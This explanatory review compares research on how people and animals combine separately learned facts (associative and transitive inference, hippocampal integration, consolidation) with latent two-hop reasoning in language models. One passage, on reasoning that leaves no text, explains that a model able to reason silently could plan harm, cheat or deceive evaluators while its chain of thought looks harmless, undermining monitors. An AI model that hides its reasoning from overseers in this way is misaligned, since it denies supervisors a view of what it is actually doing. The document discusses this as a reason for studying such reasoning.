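# Combining facts learned at different times: what memory science implies for language models

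## What is inference across separately learned premises, and how is it tested?

Inference across separately learned premises means drawing a conclusion from two or more pieces of information learned at different times. Suppose a friend mentions on Monday that Russ is married to Hay, and someone else says on Thursday that Hay was born in the city of Showing. A listener who remembers both remarks can work out that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, even though nobody said so.

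Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented Russ, Hay and Showing to test language models, the programs behind chatbots. They chose these odd names because one of their models handles each as a single unit. Psychologists had already been giving people and animals problems of the same form for decades. Zeithamova, Schlichting and Preston (2012), in *The hippocampus and inferential reasoning*, give an everyday example. Someone sees a man leave the house next door with a Great Dane, sees a woman in the park with the same dog days later, and concludes that the man and woman are a couple.

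Each separately learned fact is a premise, and the element the premises share, Hay or the dog, is the bridge item. In the field's shorthand, A goes with B, B goes with C, and the learner is tested on the link between A and C.

### The laboratory tasks

The task closest to the Russ problem is associative inference, in which someone learns A with B and B with C and must then link A with C. Preston, Shrager and colleagues (2004) tested this with photographs in *Hippocampal Contribution to the Novel Use of Relational Information in Declarative Memory*. Ten volunteers studied 30 faces, each beside a different house, and then 30 new faces beside the same houses. On critical trials, they saw three faces without any houses and had to choose which of two faces had appeared beside the same house as the third.

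Transitive inference is inference about rank, such as concluding that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) gave macaques seven pictures with a hidden order, A to G. On each trial the monkeys saw two pictures. They got water for touching the one earlier in the order, and a short wait and no water for touching the later one. In training they saw only neighbours in the list, such as B and C. They were then shown B and D, which had never appeared together, and the correct choice was B.

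In acquired equivalence, two things that share a partner come to seem alike, so new learning about one spreads to the other. *Dissociating Hippocampal versus Basal Ganglia Contributions to Learning and Transfer* (Myers, Shohamy and colleagues, 2003) tests this with cartoon people and coloured fish. If two people both go with the red fish, and the first later turns out to go with the green fish as well, the expected answer is that the second also goes with the green fish, though nothing guarantees it. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* gives an everyday example in which one friend from New York is spending the summer at the Jersey Shore, so another New Yorker might have similar plans. In the fish task, the path is longer than in associative inference, since it runs from the second person through the red fish and the first person to the green fish.

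Rats can't answer questions, so researchers test this kind of inference with sensory preconditioning. In *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe* (Wong, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a rat first hears a sound that is immediately followed by a light. A day later, the light, which is the bridge item, comes with a foot shock. Two or three days after that, the experimenters play the sound alone, and the rat freezes, although the sound has never accompanied a shock.

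"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, the form that researchers use with language models. One hop leads from Russ to Hay and the other from Hay to Showing. An important difference from the animal tasks is that the question specifies two relations, marriage and birthplace, and only one answer follows from them. A volunteer in the face experiment needs only a sense that two faces belong together. A vague link between Russ and Showing might be enough for that kind of test, but it would be an unreliable basis for answering the two-hop question.

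### What makes a correct answer count

A wrong answer about Russ's spouse may mean only that the listener forgot Monday's remark, so experimenters test the premises as well as the conclusion. Preston and colleagues trained their volunteers until they scored above 85 per cent on each set of face–house pairs. Myers and colleagues mixed old pairs with new ones in the final test, gave no feedback, and counted only people who had mastered every pair in training. In that study, elderly volunteers with shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, learned as fast as healthy controls and remembered the trained pairs about as well, but only 3 of 10 passed on the new pairs, compared with 17 of 20 controls. Without the retest of the old pairs, forgetting could have explained the failure. Age may also have contributed, since the volunteers with shrinkage were older than the controls.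 For a language model, the equivalent check is to ask two one-hop questions, who Russ is married to and where Hay was born.

Guessing has caused the most trouble in tests of transitive inference. If an animal is trained only on neighbouring pairs from a list of five items, A to E, then A always earns a reward and E never does, so the animal can choose A over E without learning the order. Wynne (1995) gives this as the reason for using at least five items. A five-item list has one untrained pair without an end item, B and D, and each of these earns a reward half the time in training (Allen, 2006). Lesion studies confirm that the end pair tests something different from the inner pairs. Zeithamova and colleagues report that rats and monkeys with damage to the hippocampal system chose perfectly between the two end items but did badly on the inner pairs.

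Allen still thought that either reasoning or simpler associative learning could explain success on the B–D test. Jensen and colleagues therefore made the rewards favour the wrong answer, rather than merely balancing them. In one condition, a correct touch of A earned one drop of water, B two drops, C three and so on, so in most pairs the wrong picture had the better reward record. A simulated learner that tracked only reward never exceeded 60 per cent correct in this condition, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys still learned the order, though more slowly. Bees seem to differ from monkeys. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, a 2025 study, reached the conclusion in its title using a version of the task with odours.

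Language models can also reach an answer by a shortcut. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may simply have read a sentence that connects Yoko Ono with the song. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses a less likely combination, the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born (Camilo José Cela, in 1989). Evans thinks no model has memorised that combination, but concedes that researchers often cannot be sure. Invented facts remove this doubt. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of facts on the pattern of Russ, Hay and Showing and trained models on all the individual facts. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer as practice. The models were then tested on the other 243.

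A model could still guess correctly by luck, because it has seen only a limited number of city names. So the researchers also measured the probability a model assigned to the correct city, and compared it with the probability it assigned to answers shuffled in from other questions. This comparison would detect a model that favoured the correct city but didn't name it.

Finally, A and C must not appear together before the test. If one document mentions both Russ and Showing, a model can learn a direct link between the two words and bypass Hay. Preston and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by testing the face–face pairs before they showed the matching face–house pairs again. A rat that fears a light may be jumpy at any signal, so Wong and colleagues gave control rats the same sounds and lights, but several minutes apart. These rats froze less to the sound than rats that had experienced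 the two together. Wong, Killcross and colleagues (2026) note in *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* that fear of the sound is also absent when the light and the shock are unpaired, which rules out a natural dislike of the sound.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

*Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews and revises an influential theory of learning in the brain. According to the theory, the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, records each experience quickly, sometimes after a single exposure. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly extracts what many experiences have in common.

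Fast recording risks confusing similar memories, such as two conversations about Hay. The hippocampus reduces this risk by storing similar experiences in distinct codes, a process called pattern separation. In the region mainly responsible for it, only 1 or 2 per cent of the cells fire at a time, so two memories share few cells. The opposite process, pattern completion, recovers a whole memory from part of it. On Thursday, the name "Hay" may be enough to bring back Monday's conversation, including Russ.

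Separation keeps Monday's remark intact but leaves Russ and Showing in different records, and completion can lead from one record to the other. The title of a 2026 paper, *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, suggests that the brain can do both. Inference also does not depend entirely on the hippocampus. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* cites cases in which damage confined to the hippocampus did not impair transitive choices.

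### Weights, context and the forward pass

A language model is a network of simple computing units that reads text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. During pretraining, it does this on a very large body of text while a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern how the units affect one another. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. What the model learns in both stages is stored in its weights. The text it is currently processing, such as a user's question, is its context.

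If a prompt contains both sentences about Russ and Hay, the model can read them there and doesn't have to remember them. Training a model on the two sentences in separate documents, then having it answer from its weights, is closer to learning one fact on Monday and the other on Thursday.

To produce a token, a model runs once through its layers in a fixed order, which is called a forward pass. If it has to name the city immediately, it must get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing before it reaches the last layer. Balesni and colleagues point out that the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. The task is easier if the model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Once it writes "Hay", the word joins the context, and the second lookup can start from the first layer on a later pass. Asking the same question with and without written steps therefore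 shows how much those steps contribute.

### When the premises come together

None of the controls shows when the listener combined the two facts. This could happen on Thursday, while the listener is learning where Hay was born. Hay's name would remind the listener of Monday's remark, and the new memory would include Russ as well as the city. Schlichting and Preston (2017), in *The Hippocampus and Memory Integration*, call this integrative encoding.

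The premises could also be linked after learning, because memories go on changing during rest and sleep, a process called consolidation. Tompary and Davachi (2017) used brain imaging to follow people's overlapping memories over time, and found that the patterns of activity reorganised to reflect the overlap. In a mouse experiment described in the parietal-cortex paper, the animals learned that X predicts Y and Y predicts Z. Hippocampal cells then fired together during rest, linking X directly to Z.

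The listener may instead combine the remarks only when somebody asks, by recalling Monday's remark, using it to recall Thursday's, and working out the answer. This is called retrieval-time inference, or chaining in animal research. In Singh and Schapiro's account of the dispute, early joining makes the answer available at the test with no extra work, whereas late joining requires actively recombining separate memories.

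The answer "Showing" is the same in every case, so we can't tell from it when the premises were joined. Evidence from brain damage is also less precise than it seems. Zeithamova and colleagues observe that in the early lesion studies the injury came before training, so it could have disrupted learning, retrieval or both. Progress has depended on experiments that detect or block the joining at a particular moment.

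It is similarly unclear whether training a model leaves a direct link from Russ to Showing in the weights, or whether the forward pass connects two facts that the weights hold separately. An ordinary model has no obvious equivalent of the weekend, since its weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains it again.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Evans uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context. The reasoning may happen during training or in the forward pass. Evans acknowledges that definitions vary. A narrower one, closer to the memory experiments, also requires that the premises be missing from the context. In latent two-hop reasoning, the model combines two facts internally and answers without writing any steps. Opaque reasoning is a broader category that covers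 any reasoning that affects a model's output but that nobody can read in its text. It includes a model that has both sentences about Russ in its prompt and answers without showing how.

This matters to people who supervise AI systems because one of their main methods is to read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful or cheating at its task. The method works best if models have to write in order to think. If a model could not connect even two facts without writing out the connecting step, it would probably have to write out a complicated harmful plan too, and a monitor could catch it. If it can connect them silently, or if training has already connected them, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that the reasoning was harmless. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions as a simple test of this, but they acknowledge that the test is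 limited because the facts a model would need to deceive its evaluators may be in its context, or far more prominent in its weights than the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

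## How often do people and animals combine what they learned apart?

University students who read two related facts a few sentences apart can state the conclusion that follows from them about half the time. That figure comes from the laboratory of Patricia Bauer, a psychologist at Emory University who summarizes the research in *Self-Derivation Through Memory Integration*. Bauer uses "self-derivation" to mean producing a new fact by combining facts learned separately.

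### Real facts instead of faces and houses

Most laboratory tasks use arbitrary pairs, such as a face and a house. Bauer's studies use true facts that few people know, which makes them closer to two-hop questions. In a version for children, one story says that dolphins live in groups called pods, and another says that dolphins talk by clicking and squeaking. The experimenter then asks how a pod talks.

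Studies of adults use harder material. In *Semantic elaboration*, Bauer and Jackson (2015) had students read, for example, that the red lemur is both nocturnal and diurnal and, separately, that the word for such animals is "cathemeral". Across all the pairs, students picked the right conclusion from four options 56 per cent of the time if they had read both facts, and 27 per cent, about chance, if they had read only one. Bauer and Jackson also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while students read the conclusions. After two brief presentations, the response to a derived fact looked like the response to a well-known one. They take this as a sign that the conclusion had quickly become part of the student's general knowledge. But the students may have worked out the conclusion only when they saw it, so the recording doesn't show when they made the inference.

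Bauer's laboratory later had students produce the answer themselves instead of choosing from options. For example, students read that Duchamp's best-known work is named Fountain, and that a popular sculpture made from a urinal is called Fountain. They then had to say what Duchamp's most popular work consisted of. Nobody told them that any of the sentences were related. The 117 students averaged 50 per cent, with individual scores ranging from 3 to 93 per cent. Of the 78 who were asked whether they had noticed that some facts belonged together, about six in ten said they had, and they tended to do better. A language model that misses half of its two-hop questions is therefore not obviously worse at this than an undergraduate, though the undergraduates had read each fact only once.

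A week later the students could still produce 42 per cent of the conclusions. When they couldn't produce one, they picked it correctly from four options about half the time. So conclusions seem to last once someone has drawn them. But the students had already answered the same questions in the first session, and recalling something helps people remember it.

### Forgetting, or failing to combine?

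When people score 50 per cent on questions that require combining two facts, some of their misses must come from forgetting one or both facts. *Learning in Leaps* (Wilson, 2019), a master's thesis from Bauer's laboratory, reports a control experiment with ten students. Those who had heard both facts of a pair answered 50 per cent of the questions that required combining them, and remembered 68 per cent of the single facts they were asked about. If remembering one fact had no bearing on remembering the other, they would remember both about 46 per cent of the time. On this rough calculation, forgetting alone could explain all the misses.

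The calculation is rough because people who remember one fact of a pair are probably more likely to remember the other, and because some questions could be answered without both. Students who had heard only one fact still answered 33 per cent of the questions correctly. This was mostly due to three of the 16 topics, and without them the scores fell to 42 per cent with both facts and 23 per cent with one. Still, memory for the premises matters a great deal. In Wilson's main experiment, with 28 students, it accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in final scores. Scores on a test of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, accounted for almost none.

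A better approach is to count only the inferences for which the person has shown that they remember both premises. *Integrating across memory episodes* (Shing, Finke and colleagues, 2019) did this with children aged 9 and 10, teenagers aged 12 and 13, and young adults. Participants studied pairs, each made up of an object and a face. Some pairs shared a face, and participants knew from the start that they would have to link the objects through it. When they had both premises right, they chose the correct object 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 84 per cent for pairs that shared nothing with any other pair and so required only memory. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and some of the premises counted as remembered were lucky guesses. Even so, the extra step seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when people have the premises and know that they should combine them.

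The age groups differed most obviously in how often they remembered both premises. Out of 32 possible inferences, adults remembered both premises for 28 on average, teenagers for 24 and children for 17. When both premises were remembered, adults were also more accurate on the inferences than teenagers, and teenagers more accurate than children. But the same was true of the unrelated pairs, and the difference in accuracy between inferences and unrelated pairs did not vary reliably with age.

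Schlichting and colleagues had earlier tested children as young as six, and found that children were especially bad at inference compared with their memory for the pairs. Shing and colleagues suggest that the important change may come before the age of nine. They also point out that the earlier experiment used unfamiliar objects and tested inference only once, at the end, whereas their own participants could prepare for it. Still, inferences took the children in Shing's experiment about 1.4 seconds longer than unrelated pairs, compared with 0.5 seconds longer for teenagers and 0.7 for adults. Perhaps children do more of the combining when they hear the question, or they may find the same work harder.

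### When nobody asks

All these tests end with a question, so people know there is something to work out. Outside the laboratory, they often get no such cue. A student may hear one fact in October and another in November without anyone pointing out that they belong together.

Wilson tried to measure the difference with chains of three facts. Students heard, for example, that apricots are also called golden apples, and that the seeds of golden apples taste like almonds. For half of the chains, the experimenter then asked a question that required combining these two facts, such as what apricot seeds taste like. For the other half, the question was on the same topic but required no inference, such as where apricots grow. The students then heard that fruit seeds that taste like almonds are called stones, and were asked what apricot seeds are called. They answered correctly 59 per cent of the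 time when they had been asked the earlier inference question, and 51 per cent when they had not. They remembered the individual facts equally well in both conditions.

Wilson concludes that young adults make less use of an opportunity to combine facts when nobody prompts them. The effect is small, and the 51 per cent does not measure how often people combine facts spontaneously. The final question prompted everybody, so a student could have combined all three facts only then. Students who had already answered the first question also had an advantage on the second.

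Young children may depend much more on being asked a question before they combine facts. In experiments Wilson describes, six-year-olds tested in the same session derived 63 per cent of the new facts and still knew 60 per cent a week later. Other six-year-olds, first tested after a week, derived only 21 per cent. Wilson takes this to mean that the children did not combine the facts until they were asked. They could also have forgotten the original facts during the week. But another of Bauer's experiments supports Wilson's reading. A hint helped six-year-olds if it came just before the test, when they already had both facts, but not if it came between the two facts and told them that the next one would be related.

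Adults can also fail to use something they remember well. In the classic demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before seeing the puzzle, the students had memorised three stories, supposedly for a separate recall test. In one, a general captures a fortress by splitting the army into small groups and sending them down different roads at once.

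Some students read an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of these 12 found the solution. Without that sentence, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave a partial solution and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups had recalled the story of the general about equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

Gick and Holyoak then made the connection easier to notice by dropping the two irrelevant stories. Now 43 per cent of students solved the puzzle before any hint, and 76 per cent had solved it by the end. Starting on the puzzle before reading the story made no difference. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the benefit of a hint. Across Gick and Holyoak's experiments, according to Pedone (2001), typically about 10 per cent of people found the solution with no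 story, about 30 per cent with a story, and roughly another 50 per cent after a hint.

These rates probably understate how often people would combine facts like those about Russ and Hay. The fortress story and the tumour problem share only a pattern, in which several weak forces converge on a target. They have no bridge item, like Hay's name, to bring the earlier story to mind. But the experiments do distinguish between having the information, being able to use it, and thinking of using it, which a single score does not. A language model that fails a two-hop question may likewise hold both facts and be able to connect them in other circumstances.

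### Losing the inference and keeping the premises

Damage to some parts of the brain can impair inference in animals and people who still remember the premises. In 1996 Bunsey and Eichenbaum trained rats on pairs of odours, A with B and B with C. Rats with damage to the hippocampus learned the pairs as well as intact rats did, but only the intact rats then treated A and C as belonging together. The next year Dusek and Eichenbaum reported a similar result for ranked odours, in rats whose hippocampus had lost its normal connections.

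The second result is harder to interpret. Dusek and Eichenbaum thought a correct choice between B and D was unambiguous evidence of inference, but Allen thinks simpler learning could explain it. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, argue that this simpler learning relies on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and doesn't critically need the hippocampus. They gave volunteers midazolam, a sedative thought to disrupt the hippocampus. The volunteers became much worse at recalling what they had learned, but better at choosing B over D when they were not reasoning consciously about the order. Greene (2007), in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, had already objected that the drug may not shut down the hippocampus, and that its effects on other regions could explain the improvement. The disagreement matters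 less for tasks in which people simply learn that two things go together.

Some of the clearest human evidence comes from one such task. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Normal Associative Inference and Memory Integration* (Spalding, Schlichting and colleagues, 2018) compared five people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, with ten healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone studied 45 sets of overlapping pairs of objects. The patients learned the pairs normally but did significantly worse than the healthy group at linking A with C.

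Failure to notice the overlap cannot explain this result, because the experimenters told everyone before the inference test that A and C were related through B. Forgetting is harder to rule out. The patients remembered the A–B pairs less well when retested after the inference test, possibly because the later B–C pairs had interfered. The study also had only five patients. Myers and colleagues found the same general pattern for hippocampal damage in elderly volunteers.

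Besides the hippocampal exceptions, *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* cites evidence that damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex can leave transitive choices intact. People and animals probably have more than one way to reach the right answer, and an injury may remove only one of them.

Spalding's patients, like the animals in the early lesion studies, were injured before they learned the pairs, so their results don't show when the brain combines them. Temporary disruption is more informative. In *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The volunteers had learned which cues went together and which cues led to a reward. During the test, when the pulses should still have been having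 an effect, they did worse at choices that required them to infer an outcome, but not at choices based on outcomes they had experienced.

Their memory for the cue pairs did not differ significantly from that of volunteers who received sham stimulation, although the researchers concede that their design could not rule out a small contribution from memory. If the result holds, inference depends on this network at the moment of choice. The network may be needed then to join the premises, or to use a link that the volunteers formed during learning.

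## How are premises joined at the time of learning?

Researchers have proposed two ways for the brain to join premises during learning. In integrative encoding, the new fact brings back the memory of the old one, and the brain stores the two together. In the other, the brain comes to represent A and C with some of the same cells over many repetitions, because both keep appearing with B. This second way doesn't depend on recalling any particular occasion.

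### What happens when the second fact arrives

Integrative encoding starts with pattern completion, which depends on a region of the hippocampus called CA3. When the listener hears Hay's name on Thursday, it brings back Monday's remark about Russ while they are still taking in the new remark.

The revived memory of Hay with Russ doesn't match the new remark, which puts Hay with Showing. In what Singh and Schapiro call comparator models, a neighbouring region, CA1, compares the revived memory, which it receives from CA3, with current information from the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main connection with the rest of the cortex. When the two differ, CA1 signals that something is new. The hippocampus then stores the new information along with the revived memory, in overlapping codes. When somebody later asks about Russ, the listener can retrieve the link to Showing directly from the joined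 memory, as Schlichting and Preston explain.

The evidence for the mismatch step is fairly indirect. In *Repetition suppression in the medial temporal lobe and midbrain is altered by event overlap*, CA1 was the only part of the hippocampus that became more active across overlapping pairs. Overlap also produced responses that usually go with novelty, even when people had seen the pairs before. A mismatch detector should respond this way, but CA1 might also have become more active because it was joining the memories.

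### Signs of joining during learning

In an early demonstration, *Integrating Memories in the Human Brain* (2008), Shohamy and Wagner scanned 24 college students during an acquired-equivalence task with faces and scenes. In an example from Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, students have seen Mary's face paired with an oak tree and a sunset, but John's only with the oak tree. The test is whether they also link John with the sunset. The students made this kind of choice 81 per cent of the time, according to *Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* (2024), when guessing would give 50 per cent.

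The students who generalised most had shown more activity in the hippocampus and in a dopamine-producing part of the midbrain while learning the pairs. Hippocampal activity during the test was unrelated to how well they did. Shohamy and Wagner concluded that the students had joined the memories before the test.

However, the lack of a correlation in 24 people is weak evidence, and *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships* (Berens and Bird, 2017) did report one. In its acquired-equivalence task, people whose hippocampus was more active during the test generalised better. Activity in the same area at the end of learning, when people knew all the pairs but had not yet been asked to generalise, also predicted success. The hippocampus may therefore contribute at both times.

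Extra activity during learning could also simply mean that the person is learning the individual pairs well. Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston (2012), in *Hippocampal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Activation during Retrieval-Mediated Learning Supports Novel Inference*, therefore looked for the revived memory itself. Their 26 volunteers studied overlapping pairs of pictures, such as a zucchini with a pail and the pail with a truck. In some sets, the third picture was a scene, such as a lake, rather than an object. The researchers trained a program to detect from brain activity whether someone was looking at objects or scenes. They then used it while people looked at the first pair of a set, when only two objects were on the screen, so any extra sign of a scene had to come from memory.

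The two pairs in each set alternated, and each appeared three times. The first time the first pair appeared, the scene signal was the same whatever the third picture was going to be. On the second and third showings, the signal was stronger if the missing third picture was a scene. People who showed more of this revival did better later at linking A with C. The correlation was 0.46, so revival accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people. On average, the volunteers got 92 per cent of the learned pairs right and 82 per cent of the inferences.

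Memory for the pairs predicted inference much better, with a correlation of 0.76, so the researchers controlled for it when they looked for brain activity that predicted inference. They found such activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose damage impaired inference in Spalding's patients. Activity there rose across repetitions, and people with larger rises made better inferences, with a correlation of 0.53. The relationship was weaker in the right hippocampus, where a larger fall in activity went with better inference. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus has less joining to do once the combined memory is established.

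The volunteers had a reason to look for connections. They took a test with inference questions after each of the six scanning runs, so after the first run they knew to expect such questions. The program could also detect only what kind of picture people were remembering, not which one.

A later experiment comes closer to the Monday and Thursday case. Morton, Zippi and Preston (2023), in *Memory reactivation and suppression modulate integration of the semantic features*, had 30 people learn 120 pairs, each of an object and a famous person or place. About 24 hours later, they learned in the scanner to pair the same objects with new objects. Nobody told them about the overlap or warned them about the inference test.

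To find out what the volunteers were remembering, the researchers turned the Wikipedia article about each person, place and object into a list of numbers that represented its content. They then searched for brain regions whose activity followed the numbers for the absent person or place. Activity in one such region, towards the back of the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), supported joining. The front part of the hippocampus carried patterns that combined features of A and C, as integrative encoding requires.

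The old memory did not always come back. Further forward in the medial prefrontal cortex, activity sometimes resembled the pattern for the absent person or place less than the patterns for other people or places, which the researchers interpret as suppression. When this happened, the hippocampus seemed to combine the old and new memories less. Suppression may be useful, because bringing back an old memory can interfere with learning a new one. But it also means that premises sharing a bridge item are not always joined.

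These human experiments show that revival and later inference are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Zeithamova and colleagues cite a stronger test in rodents by Iordanova and colleagues. An animal that learns to fear one place may also become afraid of an overlapping place it visited earlier. When the experimenters blocked changes in hippocampal connections during the later, fearful experience, the fear no longer spread to the earlier place.

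### Joined and separate codes

Reviving an old memory doesn't determine how the brain will store it. In *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus*, Schlichting, Mumford and Preston (2015) showed 26 people each picture on its own, before and after they learned the overlapping pairs. The researchers counted it as integration if the brain's responses to A and C became more alike, and as separation if they became less alike.

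Integration and separation happened in the same people. In the rear part of the hippocampus, responses to A and C became less alike. In the front part, they became more alike when people had learned A with B thoroughly before they met B with C, though this was clear only on the right side. When the two pairs alternated, responses there became less alike. In one area in the middle of the medial prefrontal cortex, responses to A and C became more alike in both conditions.

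The volunteers answered 90 per cent of the surprise inference questions correctly and did about equally well in both conditions. The researchers also compared A and C only in sets for which the volunteer had made the right inference. So people can draw a conclusion even when a brain region has made its representations of the premises more distinct. They may use a combined representation in another region, or they may recall two separate memories during the test and combine them.

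The hippocampus contains several regions, called subfields, which might treat the same memory differently. Schlichting, Zeithamova and Preston (2014), in *CA1 Subfield Contributions to Memory Integration and Inference*, examined which subfields link memories from different times. Molitor, Sherrill and colleagues (2020), in *Memory reactivation during learning simultaneously promotes dentate gyrus/CA2,3 pattern differentiation*, connected the subfields with the revival of memories during learning. Their 26 volunteers learned to pair a face or scene with an abstract shape, and then a shape with an unfamiliar object.

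When the face or scene was strongly reactivated during the second stage, its representation in CA1 became more like the object's. In a combined region of the dentate gyrus, CA2 and CA3, the two representations became less alike. This fits theories in which the dentate gyrus and CA3 keep similar memories apart while CA1 represents what they have in common. The same reactivation can apparently leave both a joined record and a separate one. However, the bridge item in these measurements differed slightly between the pairs, because the shape in the second pair was a blend of 80 per cent of the original and 20 per cent of another shape.

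Having both integrated and separate records of events would be useful if the two served different purposes. Liu, Johansson and Bramão tested this in *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, using short films of characters from the computer game The Sims 4. Each of their 36 volunteers saw character A interact with B, and later saw C interact with B, while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. For comparison, the volunteers also saw films with two new characters. They saw every film five times.

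While people watched B with C, their brain activity was unusually similar to their activity during the matching film of A with B at some moments, and unusually different at others. Similarity predicted whether they would later link A with C, while difference predicted whether they would know which characters had actually appeared together.

Earlier work by Carpenter and colleagues had suggested that people lose detail when they join memories. In the film study, people who correctly linked A with C were more likely to know that the two had never met, so joining the memories did not obviously make them lose detail. But someone who remembers a film well will probably do better on both questions about it, which could hide a small loss.

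None of these experiments reveals what a joined memory contains. Similar responses to Russ and Showing could reflect only a vague link, which would not be enough to answer a two-hop question.

### Overlap without revival

The hippocampus may also link A with C without bringing back either original experience. Singh and Schapiro describe a neural network model of this called C-HORSE (Complementary Hippocampal Operations for Representing Statistics and Episodes). Its layout follows the anatomy of the hippocampus, where information from the entorhinal cortex reaches CA1 by two pathways.

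The trisynaptic pathway, the longer of the two, runs through the dentate gyrus and CA3. It does the fast, pattern-separated recording that the older theory assigned to the whole hippocampus. The shorter monosynaptic pathway runs straight from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. It learns more gradually and represents similar experiences with overlapping sets of cells. CA1 was also more active than CA3 in one study that Singh and Schapiro cite, with activity levels of 35 per cent and 18 per cent respectively.

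Suppose the short pathway has to learn that A goes with B and that C goes with B. Each time a pair appears, the pathway's connections change a little. Because A and C both lead to B, they come to activate some of the same cells after enough repetitions, and the learner can use this overlap to connect them. The learner doesn't have to remember A–B while studying B–C.

The two routes therefore need different conditions. Integrative encoding can work after one exposure to each fact, if learning the second revives the memory of the first. It can also work when someone learns every A–B pair before any B–C pair, because the long pathway protects old memories from new ones. The short pathway needs many exposures, with the two kinds of pair mixed together. Learning only B–C pairs for a while could damage what it had learned about A–B pairs, since both depend on the same cells.

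The short pathway barely helps someone who hears one remark on Monday and another on Thursday. They have to revive Monday's memory on Thursday or combine the two remarks later. But someone who keeps hearing both facts in mixed order for months could come to associate Russ with Showing without ever having thought of them together. Training a language model is more like the second case. It makes many small changes to shared weights as the model processes a mixture of documents, and doesn't require the model to recall one document while reading another.

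The best evidence that the two pathways learn at different speeds comes from mice. Nakashiba and colleagues cut off the long pathway by blocking the connection from CA3 to CA1. After a single shock in a particular place, these mice showed less fear of that place than normal mice did. But they learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool over several days as quickly as normal mice. The experiment supports the division of labour, but neither task required inference, so it doesn't show that the short pathway can link A with C.

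CA1 matures by about age two, while the dentate gyrus and CA3 keep developing into adolescence. Infants remember single episodes poorly but can make some kinds of inference, which would make sense if they relied on the short pathway.

A joined code in CA1 could have come from either pathway, because both end there. In Molitor and colleagues' experiment, revival is the better explanation. The volunteers finished learning the A–B pairs before they started on B–C, an order that should suit the short pathway least, and A and C became more alike in CA1 when revival was strong. Schlichting and colleagues also saw integration in the front of the hippocampus after this kind of learning, but not when the pairs alternated. However, Singh and Schapiro cite behavioural experiments in which signs of joining emerged only when the pairs were mixed.

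Singh and Schapiro think the hippocampus probably uses both routes, and also combines separate memories at the test, depending on the conditions. They know of no model that does all three, and C-HORSE cannot yet do integrative encoding. Brain scans rarely show which process is at work, partly because REMERGE, a model that links memories only at the test, can produce much the same activity.

### Should a joined memory give a fast answer?

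Both routes put the link between A and C in memory before the test, so people should answer an inference question about as quickly as a question about a premise. In Shohamy and Wagner's study, the students who generalised most showed this pattern, answering almost equally fast on trained and untrained pairs. Across the whole group, the more students generalised, the less they slowed down on the untrained pairs, with a correlation of −0.69.

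Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. De Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova (2023), in *Generalization and false memory in acquired equivalence*, followed the original procedure closely, but their participants generalised only about 55 per cent of the time. Even the people who generalised most took much longer to respond to untrained pairs than to trained ones. People chose at about chance when each untrained pair first appeared in the test, and their scores rose as the pairs were repeated, so they may have been making the connections during the test.

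*Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* reports another attempt, with 107 students. The researchers suspected that the choice of wrong answers mattered, so they tested two versions of the task. In one, each question always had the same wrong scene. In the other, the wrong scene kept changing, so students could also learn which face and scene appeared together most often. Neither version reproduced the original pattern. The correlation between generalising and slowing down was −0.06 in the first and 0.19 in the second, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

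These results are evidence against the claim that people routinely join memories in this task. They are weaker evidence about how joining works, because many of the students barely generalised. In the version with fixed wrong answers, even the students who remembered at least 80 per cent of the trained pairs averaged no better than chance on the untrained ones. Acquired equivalence may be a poor task for studying a general mechanism, since Mary liking sunsets doesn't imply that John does.

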